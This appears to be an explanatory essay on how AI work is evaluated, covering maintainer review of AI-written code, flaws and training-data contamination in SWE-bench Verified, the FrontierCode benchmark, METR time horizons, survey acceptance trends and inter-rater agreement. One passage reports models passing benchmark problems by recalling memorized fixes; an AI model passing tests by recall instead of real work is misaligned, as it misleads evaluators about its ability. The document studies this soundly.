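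The adjustment makes sense if maintainers turn down good AI code as often as they turn down good human code. But the 68% comes from only 47 changes, so sampling error could make it 13 points too high or too low. That error alone could put the adjusted acceptance rate anywhere from just under half to about 70%.

Maintainers rejected a third of the human-written code that their own projects had merged. METR attributes this partly to personal judgement about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated most of the human changes as nearly done. A project's standards may also have changed since the original merge.

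The humans had an important advantage because their changes were final versions, usually after a maintainer's feedback, while each AI model had a single attempt. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any, although real pull requests usually need them. METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects better instructions would solve many of the problems.

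After the adjustment, the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and 43 for pytest, a testing tool. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the project has higher standards or the reviewer was unusually strict.

Test scores rose faster than acceptance rates, by about 10 points a year. This would mean that tests are becoming a worse guide to whether a maintainer would merge the code, but METR considers the evidence weak. The difference shrinks to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

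### Why reviewers rejected code that had passed

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and others didn't properly solve the problem even though they passed the tests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than that of the Anthropic models.

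METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, examined the faults in more detail. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. These issues had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers, who were not maintainers of these projects, reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged none fit to merge without further work.

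| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Only the first fault was much rarer in the code that passed. Four passing attempts are too few for firm conclusions, but tests of the core function are unlikely to reveal whether the documentation is good. The instructions also explain some of the faults. They didn't ask for documentation in the project's style, so one more sentence might have helped. But they told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, and three of the four passing attempts still had formatting errors.

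In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece of text at given positions and counts each visible character as one. This is difficult because a computer stores some visible characters, such as the emoji of a family of four, as several joined characters. The agent's function handled this correctly and passed all 26 tests. However, it was longer than the human version, checked its inputs unnecessarily and used its own code to count characters when the project already had a function for that. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. Users of the function wouldn't notice these problems, but the maintainers of the project's eight million lines of code would.

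Both projects are large and have high standards. METR points out that much other software has looser requirements, and a small company might have used the text-cutting function as it was.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly for this reason. It had reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers checking each one, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

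In 49 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to show information about the types of data in a program. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem is based on a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The problem's description covers only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

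In a separate audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI says such faults arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change and have no reason to allow for other solutions.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that relied only on the descriptions would have trouble scoring much above 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, and the faulty problems could have accounted for most of the remaining failures.

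OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, since both are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini could reproduce the exact fix from just a problem's identification number.

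SWE-bench Verified scores can therefore be too low because tests reject working code, or too high because tests miss faults or models remember answers. These errors may not cancel out. Faulty tests are especially misleading when models remember answers, since a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` from the original code can pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't seen that code would fail.

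METR found far fewer wrongly rejected solutions than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. But METR didn't choose these changes at random, and OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing. If METR missed some valid solutions, the models it tested deserved a somewhat higher acceptance rate across all attempts, but the 38% would stay the same because it covers only code that passed the tests.

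### FrontierCode: maintainers write the standard, software applies it

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched a benchmark called FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and each task took them over 40 hours. The grading is automatic and combines several methods, so the maintainers don't read the models' answers (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

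| What the criteria cover | How the system checks it |
|---|---|
| Whether the change solves the problem | Hidden tests; on complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the solution |
| Whether it breaks anything or violates formatting rules | The project's own commands |
| Whether the model's own tests are meaningful | The system runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Whether it changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
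| Whether the code is well written | A language model compares it with the maintainer's description |

The adapted tests address the `get_annotation` problem, because a solution no longer fails for using a different name. Each task's author also tries to get a passing grade with a deliberately bad solution, and then checks that a valid but unusual solution passes.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One that meets them all gets a weighted score, which minor faults such as poor readability can bring below 100%. This resembles the critical-failure rule in OfficeTown, except that solutions that meet every blocker still receive different scores.

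One task shows how strict a blocker can be. A program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the model has to create a single function that handles all of them. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way. But Opus 4.8 failed the task because if a developer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

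Cognition released the second version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. Its tasks come from 55% more projects, it has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change almost twice as many lines of code. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared, and the gaps between models grew.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
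| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports the newest score, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero and none can score above 100%, so Fable 5.2 must have met every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If its passing solutions averaged 90%, it met every blocker in about 55% of attempts.

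Part of the new difficulty comes from criteria for thoroughness, which cover requirements that the request doesn't state. If the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the model should fix both. These criteria resemble the wide tests that OpenAI counted as faults. The difference is whether a competent developer could infer the extra requirement from the request and the code. A developer could find a second copy of a bug by searching the code, but couldn't guess that the fix for one mathematical bug should include fixes for two unrelated ones. What a developer should be expected to infer is a matter of opinion, and Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check its maintainers' judgments.

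Lu and colleagues are confident that maintainers would approve any solution that meets their criteria. Maintainers could check this using METR's method, reviewing a sample of the passing solutions without knowing their source, but the announcement describes no such trial. It reports an 81% reduction in errors compared with other benchmarks, but in one place "errors" means only bad solutions that pass, and in another it also includes good solutions that fail.

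FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than that of real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found subtle problems in the originals. Some code that maintainers merged would presumably fail. A score of 49.1% is therefore more impressive than it looks, and it would be easier to interpret if Cognition also published human developers' first-attempt scores.

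### Whether the rejected code needs only minutes of repair

METR's 2025 estimates partly support the view that missing documentation and untidy formatting are trivial to fix. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four test-passing attempts mergeable, and 15 minutes for the text-cutting function. The average for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed the tests. The attempts that passed needed roughly half as much estimated repair time as those that failed, so the tests were informative even though none of the code was ready to merge.

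But 26 minutes is a third of the 1.3 hours that the human developers needed on average to do the work. METR calls its estimates very rough. Its researchers made them by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, while a maintainer has no finished version and must find the faults before fixing them. The estimates also come from a single model released in early 2025, and a newer agent might make the repairs itself in response to a short comment.

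The maintainers' progress ratings from 2026 cover far more code. The maintainers rated about a third of the rejected AI changes that had passed the tests as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable (11 of the 35 percentage points between the pass rate and the acceptance rate). Many of those probably needed only small corrections. They rated the other two thirds as further away, so the reply is right about a sizeable minority of the rejected code.

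Repair time is also a poor measure of how serious a fault is. A developer would need only a minute or two to correct the split warnings in Opus 4.8's solution, and FrontierCode's score of zero is harsh for someone who reads every line before merging. But if a developer merges whatever passes the tests, the fault would stay in the program until a later change to the warning function exposed it.

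## Whether longer tasks are harder, and how fast ratings rise

METR, which had maintainers review AI-written code, is better known for charting the length of tasks AI can complete. On its software tasks, AI models succeed far less often when the work would take a person longer. Ratings of other work follow this pattern only partly. Win rates in GDPval also decline with task length, but the acceptance rate in the MIT worker survey falls only slightly, and agents in the Remote Labor Index do at least as well on long projects as on short ones. These results suggest that a business can't divide work between AI and its staff by task length alone.

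### Measuring ability in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the model has to pick out the shell script from four file names. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

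METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the results. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the function's input is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the model's time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

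OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. o3 itself may work much faster. It also fails on many shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

### A steep curve and a flat one

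Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the survey's 60,845 ratings. They express it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of acceptance. An acceptance rate of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, or log-odds of 0.41. Their result is:

log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time a person needs)

The time has to be in minutes, because the equation then gives 60% for the median task of 165 minutes, which matches the overall acceptance rate. With the time in hours, it would give 71%.

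Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the curve for METR's data and found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as the survey's. A single model's results fall even more steeply, since an 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon implies a slope of about 2. The re-estimated slope is probably lower because it combines models as different as GPT-2 and o3. To make the three slopes comparable, all the curves in the table pass through the survey's value at 100 minutes, so the last two columns are not METR's actual success rates.

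| Time a person needs | Survey's slope (0.27) | METR's slope, all models (1.08) | METR's slope, one model (about 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% | 92% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | 35% | 18% |

If success fell with task length as quickly as the steepest slope implies, a manager could delegate ten-minute tasks and expect few failures. The survey's slope is flatter, and under it she would have to correct or reject about a third of those tasks, and their length would hardly help her choose what to delegate.

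When Mertens and colleagues compared only tasks within the same occupation, the survey's slope fell to 0.17 but didn't disappear, so it isn't just a result of combining different occupations. Half of the 22 job families have a clear downward slope, between 0.14 and 0.39, and the other half have no detectable slope. Computer and mathematical work has a slope of 0.29, so the difference from METR can't be due to software as a subject. However, the survey's answers about software are short texts, while METR's models usually have to produce something that works.

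### Why the curves differ

Unlike METR's data, the survey has no tasks that take only a few seconds, such as picking out a shell script. Models nearly always pass these tasks, which could make METR's curve steeper. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

Difficulty doesn't rise uniformly with length in METR's data either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed a later set of 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, as tasks get longer, they barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder outside that range. That alone could flatten the curve in a survey of ten-minute tasks, but most of the MIT survey's tasks take between one and ten hours, a range in which METR's tasks do get harder.

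Mistaken time estimates are a more serious possibility. The survey relies on workers' estimates, whereas METR timed people at work. If a worker reports five hours for a task that takes one, an easy task ends up among the long ones and the curve flattens. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting from METR's slope and adding errors to the reported times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when half of the times were wrong by a factor of more than 5.5, which they consider implausible. But people differ a lot in speed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. Smaller errors, of a factor of two or three, could still explain part of the gap.

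Combining results from strong and weak models can also flatten a curve, as it seems to do in METR's data. It has little effect in the survey, where few individual models have a steeper curve than the overall one.

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. In one possible interpretation they offer, each task has a number of critical steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the whole task. The slope then depends on how fast the number of critical steps grows with task length, and on how much the number of steps a model can manage varies between attempts. If this variation is the same in both studies, and a METR task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps, then the survey's slope implies that a survey task ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many. This seems plausible, because one bug can stop a whole program from working, while a long report with one weak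 paragraph may still be acceptable.

The workers' grading may also be part of the explanation. Because of the 700-word limit, an answer to a two-day task was about as long as an answer to a ten-minute one. Properly checking the answer to the longer task would take far more work, which a worker in a paid survey probably wouldn't do. In GDPval, where graders spent over an hour on each comparison, performance did decline as tasks got longer. GDPval's tasks are also open-ended, so open-endedness alone can't explain a flat curve.

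Careless verdicts would also flatten the curve, because a verdict unrelated to the quality of the answer wouldn't vary with the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the judgements is unlikely to bias their estimates much. They are right that it can't be the whole explanation, since nearly three quarters of the verdicts would have to be unrelated to quality to turn the table's 83%, 62% and 35% into the survey's figures. But a smaller share of careless verdicts, together with overlooked mistakes in long answers and errors in the reported times, could account for a good part of the difference.

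Lenient grading can't explain the flat curve in the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators rejected at least 84% of each model's work in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety attributes the flat curve to the variety of projects. Professionals can quickly transcribe music or playtest a live video game, which current models can't do, while models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. Length may still matter among projects of the same type. A moderate decline would also be hard to detect with so few successes. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects, which would average four per group if the projects were divided into five groups by length.

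### How much acceptance rises each year

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues took the best models of each period and added their release dates to the equation:

log-odds of acceptance = 0.44 − 0.31 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.41 × (years since January 2023)

The last term raises the odds of acceptance by about half every year, whatever the task's length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the acceptance rate was about 60% for the best models of spring 2024 and just over 70% for those of summer 2025. Across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours, the rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The failure rate would halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

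Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same margin at all task lengths, while larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues' equations imply that models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 10 points on ten-minute tasks but by only 6 on 1,000-minute tasks. Models from 2025 beat older ones by 8 or 9 points at both lengths. They suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine steps.

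This broad improvement is a "rising tide", whereas in a "crashing wave" models quickly go from failing at a task to succeeding at it. With a slope of 2, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 20% of five-hour tasks, and a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete about 65%. On the survey's trend, the completion rate would take about five years to rise by that much. Workers would therefore have more warning than in a crashing wave, but few kinds of written work would be safe from AI.

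If the trend continues, workers will accept 88 to 97% of the best models' answers by 2030, depending on task length. The projection is 85 to 96% for work of at least average quality and 78 to 91% for superior work. The equation gives about 93% for a task of median length in January 2030.

The projection uses five quarters of progress to predict more than four years ahead. It assumes that the yearly gain in log-odds stays constant and that the curve keeps its shape near 100%, where there is little data. A different formula for the curve gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to keep increasing at the past rate, and hardware and algorithms may improve more slowly.

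The equation also assumes that workers would eventually accept nearly everything. But METR's maintainers rejected a lot of human-written code. If workers would also reject one in ten of their colleagues' good answers, no model could have an acceptance rate much above 90%.

The survey's trend is slower than GDPval's, however. On GDPval, the win-or-tie rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, from spring 2024, to 38.8% for GPT-5, from August 2025, a gain of 1.5 in log-odds. The survey's trend gives a gain of only 0.5 over about the same period. GDPval's scores then rose even faster, although OpenAI also changed the tools and may have changed the graders. The survey's projection may therefore turn out not to be an "upper bound".

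### Why a doubling time misleads

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task on which models achieve a given acceptance rate doubles every 2.7 months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Doubling time depends on how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, as well as on how fast models improve, so the difference does not by itself show that AI is improving faster at general office work than at software.

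Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds by the slope times log₁₀(2), or 0.301. The doubling time is how long models take to make up this loss:

doubling time in years = slope × 0.301 ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

For the survey, this gives 0.308 × 0.301 ÷ 0.411, which is 0.226 years or 2.7 months. With a slope of 1.08 and the same yearly gain, the doubling time would be 9.5 months. METR's doubling time of seven months and slope of about 2 imply a yearly gain of roughly 1 in log-odds, about two and a half times the survey's, so the models improved faster on METR's tasks even though its doubling time is longer.

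Because acceptance rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can greatly increase the length of task a model "can do". In the March version of the survey, the task length with a 50% acceptance rate rose from three or four hours to a week in just over a year. An office worker would hardly have noticed the change, because the acceptance rate for any given task rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

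The doubling time fell from 3.8 months in the March version to 2.7 months in the July version. This does not necessarily mean that progress accelerated, because the yearly gain in percentage points hardly changed and part of the fall comes from a flatter curve (the overall slope was 0.31 in March and 0.27 in July). In the July version, the doubling time is shortest for superior work, at 1.6 months, yet the failure rate falls most slowly at that standard, taking 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in acceptance rates.

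### METR's newest results

Doubling times are more informative for METR's tasks, where length does predict difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table adds earlier figures from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

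| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the model's horizon could have been anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain, and Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of them are expert estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%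 in every version of the analysis.

METR's update also includes open-ended work, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both.

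Horizons measured on real work are also much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on research tasks inside Google and OpenAI, the latter from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gap is too large for the extrapolation alone to explain.

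The MIT survey has similarly short 80% horizons. Its best models never reached an 80% acceptance rate on tasks longer than about five minutes, while METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A short 80% horizon can mean that models are unreliable even at small jobs, but also that some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy. If a fifth of the requests were like that, even a perfect worker would barely reach 80% at any task length. METR largely avoids this problem because people have completed most of its tasks.

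## How far experts agree with one another

An acceptance rate can stay well below 100% even when every request is clear, because graders may disagree about what is acceptable. Inter-rater agreement, which is how often two graders give the same output the same verdict, was about 71% in GDPval and 94% in the Remote Labor Index. These figures can't be compared directly, because the Index's evaluators would agree far more often by chance.

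### Correcting for chance

Suppose two office managers each read the same 100 memos and accept 90 of them. If both chose at random, they would both accept about 81 memos and both reject about one, so they would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the managers agreed on 91 of 100 memos, and chance alone would produce agreement on 82, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

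GDPval's graders could also declare a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict 1 if the grader prefers the AI's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if she prefers the professional's. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The average over all pairs of graders was 70.8%. For comparison, suppose graders prefer the professional's work 55% of the time, declare a tie 10% of the time and prefer the AI's work 35% of the time. If they gave these verdicts at random, the result would be:

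| Two graders' verdicts | How often by chance | Agreement score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 43.5% | 1 | 43.5% |
| A tie and a preference | 18.0% | 0.5 | 9.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 38.5% | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **52.5%** |

With these shares, the real graders' agreement was about 39% of the way from chance to perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa because they consider it less suitable for verdicts that have an order. But weighted kappa is meant for such verdicts, and with GDPval's scoring it gives the same figure, 0.39.

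Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Chance also explains part of this high agreement. GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons, so graders voting at random in those proportions would agree at least 78% of the time.

Disagreement between graders also affects the win rates. If there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and each grader gets it wrong equally often, an error rate of about 18% would produce 71% agreement. Random errors pull every score towards 50%, so GPT-5's 39% win rate would correspond to a true rate of about 33%, and GPT-5.2's 71% to about 82%. The order of the models would stay the same, but the gaps between them would be larger than in the published scores. If graders disagree because their tastes differ, however, there is no true rate to estimate.

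### When almost everything fails

Mazeika and colleagues revised the Remote Labor Index's instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement on a sample of projects reached at least 85%. With the final instructions, agreement was 94.4%. Chance alone could produce agreement this high, because the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

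This is only an illustration, because the 2.5% comes from majority verdicts and single evaluators may have accepted more. If the 94.4% describes pairs of evaluators, they must have accepted more. Each disagreement includes one acceptance, so the 5.6% of pairs that disagreed mean that at least 2.8% of all votes were acceptances. If single evaluators accepted 5% of the work, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa about 0.41. When one evaluator accepted a deliverable, a second would have accepted it only 44% of the time. Majority voting and rechecking make the Index's scores more reliable than single votes, but the 94.4% is weak evidence of how well evaluators recognize acceptable work.

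Statisticians disagree about how to correct for chance in such lopsided data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from peer reviews. Raw agreement was 85.8%, but kappa was only 0.28, while another measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.82. These figures imply that about nine in ten of all ratings fell in the same category, so kappa puts chance agreement at 80%. AC1 puts it at 20% because it assumes that graders guess only in difficult cases. For the Index, with 5% acceptances, AC1 would be 0.94.

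AC1 better indicates whether two evaluators will give the same verdict on a typical project. Kappa is more useful for assessing an automation rate, because that rate depends entirely on recognizing the few projects that pass.

The Index's comparisons between two AI deliverables avoid most of this problem. Evaluators chose the first deliverable, the second or neither. They agreed 56.9% of the time and chose opposite deliverables 5.9% of the time, compared with 33% and 22% if they had chosen at random. In most disagreements, one evaluator preferred a deliverable and the other chose neither.

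Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often on acceptance as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. A lower agreement rate could still be better evidence of reliability, because evaluators agree less often by chance when the pass rate is closer to 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the projects in November 2026. At that rate, chance agreement is only about 52%, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.69.

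### One rating for each answer

Each answer in the MIT survey has only one rating, so nobody can calculate how often two workers would agree about an answer. Lyu and Thompson instead compared groups of workers, using their test set of 4,501 ratings. They randomly split each occupation's workers into two groups, averaged each group's scores, and checked whether the occupations with high averages in one group also had high averages in the other.

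Across 200 random splits of the sample into halves, the two halves hardly agreed: the median correlation between their average scores for 237 occupations was 0.049. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard correction for the lower reliability of half a sample, raises this to 0.093. On the usual assumptions, only about 9% of the variation in the occupations' average scores reflects stable differences between occupations, and the rest depends on which workers and tasks happened to be in the sample. Reliability was 0.065 for single tasks but 0.731 for job families, which combine many occupations.

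Reliability could be this low even if the workers graded carefully. It would be low if AI did about equally well in most occupations. Two workers in the same occupation also never rated the same answers, so a difference between their ratings may come from the tasks.

The test set is also small, with about 15 ratings per occupation from three workers. The July survey has roughly six times as many ratings per occupation, which by the same formula would raise reliability to about 0.4. Reaching 0.8 would take around 115 workers per occupation. At these sample sizes, a ranking of individual occupations mostly reflects chance differences between samples. Lyu and Thompson could tell whether workers accepted more or less than half of the answers for only 102 of the 307 occupations in the test set.

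The survey's overall acceptance rate of 60% is much more precise, because random differences between workers largely cancel out. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. Mertens and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.49 for acceptance, so 60,845 independent ratings would give a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. Even if each worker's five ratings counted as one, the margin would be 0.9 points. For an occupation with 15 ratings, it would be at least 25 points.

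A large sample doesn't remove errors that the workers share, however, such as a tendency to overlook wrong figures.

Small studies have too few ratings for disagreements between experts to average out reliably. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI agents with added instructions for medical research 0.39 points higher than agents without them. But two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, so the apparent improvement could easily be noise.

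### Carelessness or different standards

The MIT survey can't show whether experts agree on which outputs are acceptable. Suppose ten managers each read the same ten memos and accept six. They may all accept the same six, in which case the other four need work. Or they may split on every memo, with six accepting it and four rejecting it, in which case no memo is simply good or bad and a worker needs to know her own manager's preferences. The acceptance rate is 60% in both cases.

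Carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement in the survey. Workers who failed one attention check accepted about as many answers as those who failed none, but they distinguished less between old and new models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, for each year later a model was released, the odds of acceptance rise by 51% among workers who passed every check and by 40% among those who failed one. If newer models are better, the verdicts of workers who passed every check follow quality more closely. The difference is modest, though, so inattention of this kind can't explain most of the variation.

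The clearest evidence of different standards comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists used the same eight-factor rubric and instructions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

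The differences were too consistent to be careless mistakes, with some psychiatrists regularly rating replies higher than others did, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third focused on culture. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line might seem responsible to the first and off-putting to the second. Averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds, and adding more psychiatrists wouldn't solve that problem.

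The three psychiatrists do differ in strictness, since random error doesn't produce consistent gaps between raters. An employer with these three on staff would have to decide whose standard to follow before it could say how often the AI's output is acceptable. Three people are too few to represent a profession, though, and people can find principled reasons afterwards for ratings they made by instinct.

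Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessing cancer research completely disagreed on 7.7% of the multiple-choice items, such as whether a sample was large enough, but on 19.8% of the ratings on a scale. When they disagreed on a scale rating, the outlying rating was usually only one step from the others.

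Written standards and practice seem to help too. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts labelled sources using editorial standards written by other people. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.83 on the type of source and 0.69 on the second standard. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored sets of instructions for medical AI agents without first practising on shared examples. Their ICC was 0.300, and they put only 37.3% of the sets in the same category. The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to preparation, but a benefit from written standards would fit the high agreement on ProfBench's rubrics, where the experts only had to check whether an answer met a stated criterion.

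Published figures can make individual experts look more consistent than they are. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and prescriptions, and the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for the average of their ratings ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. A patient or client usually deals with only one expert, and for a single expert the Spearman–Brown formula, run in reverse, gives an ICC of about 0.37 to 0.76.

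Experts also disagree this much when they judge human work. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would reject three quarters of each other's choices, so the NeurIPS committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but far from consistently.

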